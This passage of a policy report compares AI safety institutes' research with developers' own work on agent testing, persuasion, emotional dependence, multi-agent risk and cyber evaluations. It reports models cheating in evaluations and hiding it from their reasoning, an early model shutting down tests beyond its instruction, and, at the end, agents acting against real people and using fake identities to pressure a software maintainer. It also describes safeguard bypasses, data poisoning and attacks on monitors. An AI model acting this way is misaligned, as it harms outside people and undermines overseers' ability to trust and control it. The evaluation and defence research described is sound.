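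Automatic grading also worked less well for agents. The two judging models' grades differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. This matters because developers and institutes both use models to grade tests that are too large for people to mark. AISI also used a model to grade its tests of help with crime, but those tests had single text answers, which models grade more reliably than an agent's long series of actions.

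Several institutes ran their own variations. South Korea's institute found that changing how random a model's output was had no significant effect on its safety, and that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. France's institute rewrote the instructions for the judging model, and Kenya's wrote ten new fraud tasks. After the exercise, Singapore's institute and a partner studied agents that leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes this problem as less studied than deliberate attacks.

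For the hacking part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks from two public sets, making ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time and found that most settings mattered little, while the choice of task set mattered far more than anything else. Running ten attempts instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty. Letting the agents work for longer didn't help either, because both stopped making much progress before using a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

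That 2025 result was soon out of date. In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers needed large token budgets to see what recent models could do in cyberattacks. A developer or institute that had followed the earlier result would have underestimated these models. Research on testing methods needs repeating as models improve, so a second study of the same question may be useful even if the first was done well.

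### Different bodies, different answers

Of these institutes, only AISI has published research broad enough to duplicate a substantial part of the developers' work. AISI should be judged by whether its tests find things that the developers' own tests miss, CAISI's guidance by how many testers adopt it, and CAISI's assessments of Chinese models by whether they are accurate and impartial. The smaller institutes have published little that could duplicate the companies' alignment research, because their joint publications are mostly about testing.

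Public institutes may run a greater risk of repeating one another's work than of repeating developers' work. CAISI published an article in December 2025 on how models cheat in tests of agents, and AISI published one on cheating in its cyber tests seven months later. Two such studies may be worthwhile, since cheating undermines everyone's results, but ten probably would not be. Joint exercises reduce this risk by dividing the work, and so do agreements to share findings, such as the one AISI made with Australia's institute in May 2026.

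A small institute without early access to models would add little by running one more English-language test of hacking. It can contribute more where it has something that AISI and the developers lack, such as knowledge of a language or of local crime. India announced an institute in 2025 but is not a member of the network. The third exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without India's participation, although most speakers of both languages live there.

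## Research on harms across society and across developers

The view that public institutes fill gaps left by developers should be strongest for two kinds of risk. Some harms emerge only once millions of people use AI, and companies may prefer not to publish evidence of them. Others involve several developers' models at once, so no single company is responsible for them or can easily study them. *Navigating the uncharted* (2025), by the AI Security Institute's societal resilience team, argues that government could study questions and develop remedies "that may not otherwise happen". The team's four priorities were over-reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets.

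AISI has since published strong evidence on political persuasion and useful comparisons of developers' models. It has published very little on what happens when AI agents from different companies interact, although it named that risk in its first agenda.

### Persuasion in the laboratory

AISI's largest study of society, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined political persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant to adopt a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

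The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked much better, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. They also led the March version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but a smaller share of these claims were accurate. According to the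 AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, this drop in accuracy does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but how developers finished training them mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Yet two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. An ordinary product update can therefore change a chatbot's persuasiveness as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, possibly without the developer intending it.

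The researchers also made models more persuasive on purpose. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable Meta model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political campaign could do the same without any frontier developer's knowledge, so the developers' safeguards would not prevent it.

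This is good evidence for the gap-filling view, because a company has little reason to pay for an experiment that shows how to adapt a rival's free model for propaganda. But it is less clear that the work needed a government. AISI's partners included researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and two Yale researchers, Kalla and Le (2026), ran a similar comparison without AISI. They tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

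Two independent studies of persuasion were evidently worth having. The Yale study covered companies that AISI had missed, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested models only from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. The two studies also differed in their results on instructions to use information, so the finding about facts and evidence may not hold for every model.

### What voters do with chatbots

A model that can persuade when told to may do little harm if people mostly ask it ordinary questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studied what people ask chatbots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, in which 32% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

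AISI also ran two randomised trials comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. AISI cautioned that other researchers have found that AI increased belief in misinformation.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because researchers gave the model a side to argue for in the persuasion study, while people asked it for information in the trials with voters. The main danger is therefore probably a chatbot whose operator has secretly told it what to argue. AISI knew of little evidence that anyone was using chatbots this way on a large scale. Developers can look for such use more easily because they can search their records for customers who give their models these instructions, but they cannot see what people do with models downloaded to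 their own computers.

### Emotional dependence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI have both studied the use of chatbots for emotional support. AISI surveyed 2,028 people chosen to be representative of the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, while 8% did so every week and 4% every day. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were the most common choice, well ahead of products designed as companions.

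AISI also studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. The forum has more than two million members, and during one outage posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, which AISI compared to symptoms of withdrawal. This is weak evidence of dependence because people complain when any popular service fails, and the most attached users are probably the most likely to post. AISI has also run randomised trials on emotional use, but the Trends Report gives results only from the survey and the forum.

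In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on an automated analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations and a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. So at least one developer has studied a harm its own product might cause and published an unflattering result, which the simplest account of commercial incentives would not predict.

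OpenAI could observe what people wrote, but only on ChatGPT. AISI could ask about every product, and its sample included people who use none, but it had to rely on what respondents remembered and were willing to admit. A trial is needed to show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more, because neither a survey nor usage records can distinguish the two. A trial of several companies' products by a body with no stake in any of them would be particularly useful.

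### What agents are used for

AI agents are harder to survey than people, so AISI studied the tools that developers build for them. Most of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside software such as a calendar, a web browser or a bank account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly listed tools from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them by what they let an agent do and the kind of work they help with, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

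Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. The main change was that tools that let an agent act, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%, while the share for tools that only read or analyse information fell. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* found that servers that let agents make payments increased from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency payments, which can be impossible to reverse.

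This method can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, at least four months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions to their chatbots. A regulator that saw payment tools spreading among programmers might have some months to prepare before the public began using them.

Download figures don't directly measure use, since someone may install a tool and never run it, or run one copy thousands of times. The figures were available for only about a fifth of the servers that provide these tools. They also leave out many tools that companies host for their own customers, and they overrepresent programmers.

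Companies have better records of what their customers do, and several publish summaries. Anthropic's economic reports sort conversations with Claude by occupation, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have released similar figures. Stein compared these figures with the tool data. The table shows the share of activity in each source that falls under computing and mathematical occupations.

| Source of data | What it counts | Share |
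|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet browser agent, 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot, November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Use, approximately | 36.6% |
| Claude inside other companies' software, November 2025 | Use | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, 2025 | Text processed | 58.0% |
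| AISI's study of agent tools, 2024–26 | Downloads | 92.0% |

Microsoft's figure is low partly because its researchers spread general activities over many occupations, but the other shares still range from 30% to 92%. Someone who relied on AISI's data alone would think that agents did almost nothing but write software. Data from the Claude chatbot alone would leave out much of the work that Claude does inside other products. The public and private research complement each other here because each corrects a bias in the other.

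Private companies, as well as governments, can study how people use different developers' models. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, can see how its own customers use those models.

### Work and public grants

Usage records are less informative about productivity. Anthropic can see that an accountant asked Claude to reconcile two spreadsheets, but not how long the accountant would have taken without it. A trial can measure that difference by giving AI to some workers and comparing them with others who work without it. UK AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit carried out a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, which UK AISI described in February 2026. A pilot is a modest contribution to a question that many economists are also studying, and employers have good reason to pay for this research themselves.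 The case for public research is stronger on what happens to workers whom AI replaces.

AISI also funds outside research on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the institutions and services that AI affects as well as of the AI itself. In October 2024 it invited researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each, and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards. If each stayed within the limit, the programme cost at most £4 million, or about 6% of AISI's current annual funding.

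Researchers mostly lack company usage records, and the grants could not provide them. No later post on AISI's list is devoted to the 20 projects' findings. The results may well have appeared in academic papers, where it is hard to tell which findings AISI paid for.

### Trends across many developers

A company can test its competitors' released models, and many do so when they advertise a new model of their own. But customers have reason to doubt a comparison run by a company that wants its own model to win. A public institute can give every company's models the same private test, sometimes before release.

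The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025 and combined its results in the Trends Report. The hacking tasks that models could complete on their own were doubling in length roughly every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to more than 60% in summer 2025. These trends are difficult for one company to establish because the developer of the leading model often changes.

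Such estimates also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that the latest models were ahead of its earlier trends. A yearly report may therefore be too infrequent for officials who use it to plan.

The Trends Report does not name the models or companies behind its results. This may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it makes comparisons between them much less useful. For example, AISI's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one model took about 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would want to know which had the stronger safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a source of transparency and a shared basis of evidence for government, industry and researchers. The report describes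 the whole field well, but it puts no public pressure on the company with the weakest safeguards.

Private bodies have been more open. METR and the testing company Artificial Analysis both publish results for named models, and AISI used their data to estimate how far freely available models trail the best proprietary ones. The estimated gap was four months on Artificial Analysis's general index and up to eight months on METR's tests, which use longer tasks. AISI suggested that the estimates might differ because the companies behind the freely available models concentrate on well-known tests, or because their models struggle with long tasks.

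### Models that anyone can download

The size of this gap matters because anyone can download the internal numbers, or weights, of an open-weight model. People can then run the model privately and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the model back after releasing it.

Companies have conflicting interests in how the gap between open and closed models is measured. A developer that sells access to a closed model gains if customers think open models are far behind, or if governments think open models are dangerously close. A developer of open models gains from the opposite impressions. A neutral estimate is therefore useful even if every company has already made its own.

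In July 2026, UK AISI published a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If the shorter lag continues, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model will be available to anyone, with no enforceable safeguards, about four to seven months later. Institutes that test closed models before release can give defenders slightly more notice.

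The same month, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, so AISI's participation makes the result more credible, though two separate assessments would have been a better check.

AISI has also studied protections for open models, which companies that sell only closed models have less reason to develop. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models that work with proteins reduced their dangerous abilities and left others intact. Further training could sometimes undo the protection, so governments may not be able to make open models safe with a single measure before release.

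### Agents that meet other companies' agents

Comparing individual models cannot show how they will behave together. For example, the unstable markets that the AI Security Institute planned to model would result from many agents interacting.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why markets are a concern. Ten investment funds each use an agent that sells once a share has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by one more point. Bad news then lowers the price by five points. If all ten agents sell after a five-point fall, the price falls 15 points in total. If their triggers are instead five, seven, nine and so on up to 23 points, only the first agent sells, and the price stops six points down because the second agent's trigger is seven. Testing any of these agents alone would reveal only a sale that lowers the price by one point.

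It is unclear whether real agents are as varied as the second group. Ten agents running on the same model might well react alike. Agents from different developers might differ more, but they might not, because they are trained on much of the same text. A developer could easily test ten copies of its own model, but to learn whether using several developers' models makes a market safer, someone has to put those models in the same market.

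AISI does not seem to have published an experiment in which agents from different companies interact. None of the titles and summaries on its list of posts to October 2026 describes one. For the Trends Report, it instead sorted more than 1,000 sets of finance tools for agents into five levels of autonomy, from reading trusted data to unrestricted use of a computer. New releases increasingly fell into the higher levels between December 2024 and July 2025. Stein's larger study, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, continued this monitoring. It shows that agents are gaining the means to trade and make payments, but not what they will do when other agents are trading too. Stein also notes that harms from large numbers of agents acting together are still mostly theoretical.

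The Bank of England has begun to work on how AI agents interact. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April that the Bank was working with AISI on the risks that advanced agents pose to financial stability. Separately, the Bank and its foreign counterparts were developing simulations to find out when trading agents might move together and make a crisis worse. That work might also examine how to build public goals into the agents' objectives. Breeden's letter described plans but gave no results.

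The delay is partly understandable. According to the letter, financial firms were not yet using the most advanced kinds of AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but the risk could grow rapidly. In June, the deputy governor told central bankers in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the spring's progress in AI had come as a surprise. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported that the Bank was considering "kill switches" to halt trading if faulty AI threatened the financial system. Experiments on how agents behave under stress would make it easier to decide when to use one.

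Australia's institute has gone furthest on the general problem. Its first publication was a study that it commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) starts from the observation that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe group. It divides settings by who controls the agents:

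- One organisation runs all of them and can inspect or stop any of them.
- Several organisations run them under shared rules, as airlines do when they fly between countries.
- Nobody is in charge, as on the open internet.

The study examines what could go wrong in each setting and who could prevent it. In one experiment, several agents shared a set of files. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name suggested that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that the list had been damaged and spent their time trying to recover it, even though people kept telling them that it had never existed. An organisation that owns all the agents can deal with this by restoring the system to an earlier state.

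An organisation has fewer options when the other agents belong to someone else. Suppose one shop's pricing agent adds a dollar to an item and a competitor's agent does the same. Each agent learns that the other will follow, and prices rise without either agent sending a message or either shop intending it. Neither shop can see how the other's agent reasons. The Australian study suggests that the organisations agree to share monitoring data and to pause trading when prices move together suspiciously. Competing shops may be reluctant to do this, and a competition authority would want to know what they were sharing.

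This is useful groundwork on a subject that the companies' studies of their own teams of agents mostly leave out. But it is a catalogue of risks and remedies, so an institute or developer would still have to measure how often the failures occur and whether the remedies work. It also concerns agents owned by different organisations, which might all run on the same developer's model. If different developers built the agents, researchers would also have to study whether the developers' models make the same mistakes.

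The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, also includes infrastructure and institutions for agents among its priorities for research on society's resilience.

### Gaps on paper and in practice

Progress on UK AISI's four priorities from 2025 has varied widely. Both AISI and OpenAI have studied emotional dependence. AISI also developed a way to measure how much models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime, but this does not measure how criminals are actually using AI. Work on financial instability has produced monitoring and a plan for simulations.

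Over-reliance on AI appears to have produced the least research. AISI gave energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications as examples of areas where a failure in one widely used AI system could affect many services at once. Its posts to October 2026 include no study of how far British operators depend on AI or how they would cope without it. The government can partly address the risk for banks, because the Treasury can place a company under direct oversight if its failure would threaten the financial system. According to Breeden, the Treasury had not used this power by April 2026. Developers know which companies pay them, but not what would happen to those companies' customers if the service stopped, so they could not fill this research gap alone.

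Neither side seems to have published work on two other subjects. One is how agents built on rival developers' models behave when they trade or negotiate with each other. An experiment on this would be fairly cheap, because an institute could use models that are already on sale, and AISI has much of the necessary software and expertise. If AISI still hasn't published such a study by the end of 2027, lack of access won't be a good explanation.

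Another kind of research follows the same people over several years and several products, combining what they wrote to chatbots with what happened to their health, work or relationships. No company has its competitors' records, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no general right to any company's records, though it has looked for ways to obtain some by agreement. In 2025 it planned to work with developers and the police to analyse criminals' requests to AI systems, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on society's resilience. Agreements like these could eventually give AISI a view across companies that nobody else has. But the companies whose records would look worst have the least reason to sign, so the evidence might be too favourable unless Parliament made access compulsory.

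## Model testing, where institutes and developers do similar work

Institutes and developers overlap most when they test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The institutes' tests are worth paying for only if they change what people know or do. In the best-documented cases from 2026, both sides reached similar conclusions about how well models could hack, and the institutes' scores did not visibly change a release decision. The institutes' attacks on safeguards achieved more, because they exposed serious weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI then tried to fix.

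### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results from three of the company's own tests, including Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses in real software from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

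For the third test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes from an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It did far better than earlier Claude models, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from private tests. The model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. AISI also ran it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not finish "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial systems, but it got stuck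 in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

These scores cannot be compared directly because the tests were different. But both AISI and Anthropic found a clear improvement on earlier models, and AISI's ranges tested whether the model could link many separate steps into one long attack, which Anthropic's three tests did not cover.

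Anthropic's document also summarises range tests by an outside group that it does not name. The findings closely resemble AISI's, but Anthropic puts the expert's time at over 10 hours instead of 20, so it is unclear whether the group was AISI. Anthropic included outside results in its risk assessment, but said it restricted the model because it had itself discovered that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. There is therefore little evidence that an institute's test changed that decision.

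AISI's results may have mattered more to people outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities. A company can gain from appearing to have the most powerful model. AISI independently confirmed a significant improvement, but warned that its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

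The results were soon out of date. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Different versions of a model can share a name, so anyone comparing a developer's score with an institute's has to check that both tested the same version.

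### GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its own results for GPT-5.5 alongside summaries of tests by AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular. AISI and CAISI each received a version representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer hacking requests.

| Tester | Test | GPT-5.5 | Earlier OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 simulated attacks, passed with one success in 16 attempts | 14 passed | GPT-5.4 passed 11 |
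| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in widely used software | Credible leads, but no complete working attack | No comparison given |
| AISI | Expert-level tasks, solved within five attempts | 90.5% | GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% |
| AISI | 32-step attack on a company network | 1 success in 10 attempts | GPT-5.4 never finished |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated industrial control system | Not solved | No comparison given |
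| Irregular | 11 long attack scenarios | 7 solved, 26% average success | GPT-5.4 solved 5, with 9% average success |
| CAISI | Experts working with the model by hand | Marginal improvement | Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex |

All four testers found that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than an earlier OpenAI model, but they differed on how much. The average success rate in Irregular's tests almost tripled, while CAISI's experts noticed only a marginal gain. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because CAISI's experts compared GPT-5.5 with a different model than Irregular did.

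Much of the difference between OpenAI's 14 passes out of 15 and AISI's one success in ten could come from the scoring. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeded on only 10% of attempts would pass such a test about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). OpenAI's rule is useful for finding out whether an attack is possible at all, while AISI's count also gives some idea of how reliably the model can carry it out.

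AISI's samples are small. Its percentages and margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 expert-level tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving 19 and GPT-5.4 solving 15. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded three times and GPT-5.5 once, which does not establish that Mythos Preview was better. If the four successes had been distributed at random among the two models' 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would have had at least three of them about 29% of the time.

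OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's hacking ability as "High" but not "Critical", which would require the ability to carry out new attacks on well-defended targets. AISI judged that the model might be able to attack at least a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating, so AISI's test supported the rating but did not visibly change it. The private company Irregular had also tested long attacks, which makes it harder to argue that only a public body could have provided this check. AISI probably contributed most distinctively through its industrial range, since none of OpenAI's 15 scenarios appears to involve industrial equipment.

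AISI's test of the safeguards was more revealing and found a serious fault. In six hours, its team developed a way to bypass the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI meant the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that they blocked every serious bypass that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the final safeguards would have stopped AISI's attack.

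### Tests that wear out

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the American and British institutes had jointly tested an earlier OpenAI model, o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. AISI announced the results on 18 December, when customers had been using the model for almost two weeks. The American team used Cybench for its part of the hacking tests, according to the technical report (NIST, 2024).

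Sixteen months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic tried, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative enough. GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's collection of public challenges for professionals that OpenAI did not run them on the Pro version. An institute that ran Cybench on a leading model today would almost certainly be duplicating work. AISI's private ranges avoid this problem for longer because developers cannot run them first, but models are beginning to complete those too.

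### Computing budgets and measured ability

A tester must decide how many tokens a model may use before an attempt counts as a failure. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's work with Irregular, showed the need for large budgets. AISI reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

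AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to longer tasks and other subjects. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped testing at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

AISI also measured each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task (in human working time) that the model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more than older ones from the extra tokens, so low limits also understate the progress between models. For models released over the previous year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would, for example, shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

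More computing does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that agents benefit most from more computing when they can check their own work, for example by running the code they write. Even AISI's figures for hacking are minimums, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were still improving when they reached the institute's computing limits.

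### Cheating in tests

Budgets that are too small make models look weaker than they are, while cheating can make them look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it breaks the rules of a task or goes outside the task's scope to take a shortcut, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking the testing software instead of the intended target.

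AISI found attempts to cheat in all its cyber evaluations and by every model it checked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's capability. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train their models.

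Asking the models about their cheating did not help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses another model to search for cheating, and its staff read the records of the runs behind its published results. AISI knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results, but accepts that its monitor may miss some attempts.

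Reading the records can also uncover faults that can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's earlier *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records and found such faults, including models refusing a task or failing to use their tools properly. CAISI built its own tool to search old records for cheating. Anthropic revised its earlier Cybench scores after discovering that it had marked some correct answers as wrong.

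This makes a disagreement between two testers hard to interpret. Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks and cheats on seven more to pass them. A developer that doesn't read the records would report 47%, and an institute that does would report 40%. The developer's test would look stricter only because the developer was less careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes use different tests, Raconteur reported. Common rules for reporting budgets and checking for cheating would help. But if every tester used the same tasks, they would all miss the same dangers. It would be better to standardise how testers report results and let them choose different tasks.

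Some dangers do not show up in short tests. Before letting its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking it for signs that it might act against the company. The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work. In one case, someone asked an early version to stop one test, and it shut down similar tests that other people were running. An institute with temporary access to a model would struggle to find such problems, so it has to rely on the developer to report them.

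### What the companies changed

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI on the same day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to get around its models' safeguards. The institutes found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the protected models. Anthropic patched several of them, but in one case it redesigned its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only one of many similar attacks.

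This redesign is the best evidence that an institute's test changed a product. Anthropic had also given the testers unprotected versions of its models, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores, all of which a company would hesitate to give the public. The two sides were in touch every day during critical periods.

OpenAI describes itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) as among the first to sign a voluntary agreement with the institutes. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and AISI worked together from May to August 2025 to test and improve the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models without protections, and internal guidance on its safety policies.

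Everyone involved had a reason to present the collaboration as a success. NIST said both companies' accounts described concrete improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. The faults were probably real, since a company gains little by admitting that government testers defeated its safeguards. It is harder to judge how much the repairs helped, because Anthropic's account does not compare how often attacks succeeded before and after them.

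Other people might also have found some of the faults that the institutes found. Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses, and finds that they submit many varied reports while specialist teams find subtler problems. If that is right, the institutes complement the public programme, but their contribution is smaller than the full list of faults they found.

AISI has since begun attacking the monitors that companies use internally to watch their AI systems, according to AISI's list of posts. Only the companies have these monitors, so outsiders need their consent to test them. Outside tests are especially useful here because customers and bounty hunters cannot find the faults.

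### Joint research

Institutes and developers sometimes run studies together. In October 2025, AISI announced research on data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker adds text to a model's training data that teaches the model a hidden fault. The partners found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

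The partners did the work only once, so neither duplicated the other, although the work would appear under both in a count of topics. It is harder to tell whether they brought different skills to a question that mattered to the public, or whether AISI was helping Anthropic with its own agenda.

Anthropic and AISI plausibly have complementary skills, since Anthropic knows how large models learn from their data and AISI employs specialists in attacking AI systems. The finding also concerns every developer, which strengthens the case for public funding. A public partner might make it harder to withhold an awkward result.

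But Anthropic also had good reasons to study the problem by itself, since it trains its models partly on text from public websites that outsiders can edit. It might have done the same research without AISI, whose researchers could then have studied something companies were less likely to, such as Britain's dependence on AI in essential services. Researchers might also find it awkward to criticise a company whose staff they work with. The unflattering result eases this concern only slightly, because it reflects on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic in particular.

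The study fits both interpretations. Choosing between them would require knowing who proposed the question, what each partner contributed and whether Anthropic could have delayed or prevented publication.

In December 2025 AISI expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding on research. Its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk abilities, tests of safeguards and research on society's resilience. AISI was already working on all three subjects, so the agreement is not evidence that Microsoft set its agenda and may simply give AISI better access for work it wanted to do anyway.

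That access does not necessarily lead to published results. Judging by their titles and summaries, AISI's posts to October 2026 cover tests of named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese companies, but none from Google or Microsoft. AISI may well have tested Google and Microsoft models privately, in which case the companies and the government learned from the results but customers and other researchers did not.

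### When a test reached real people

Testing models for dangerous abilities can cause harm, and each additional tester creates another opportunity for an accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, in 122 runs. In ten of these runs, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

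AISI identified 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Some cases were connected because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code.

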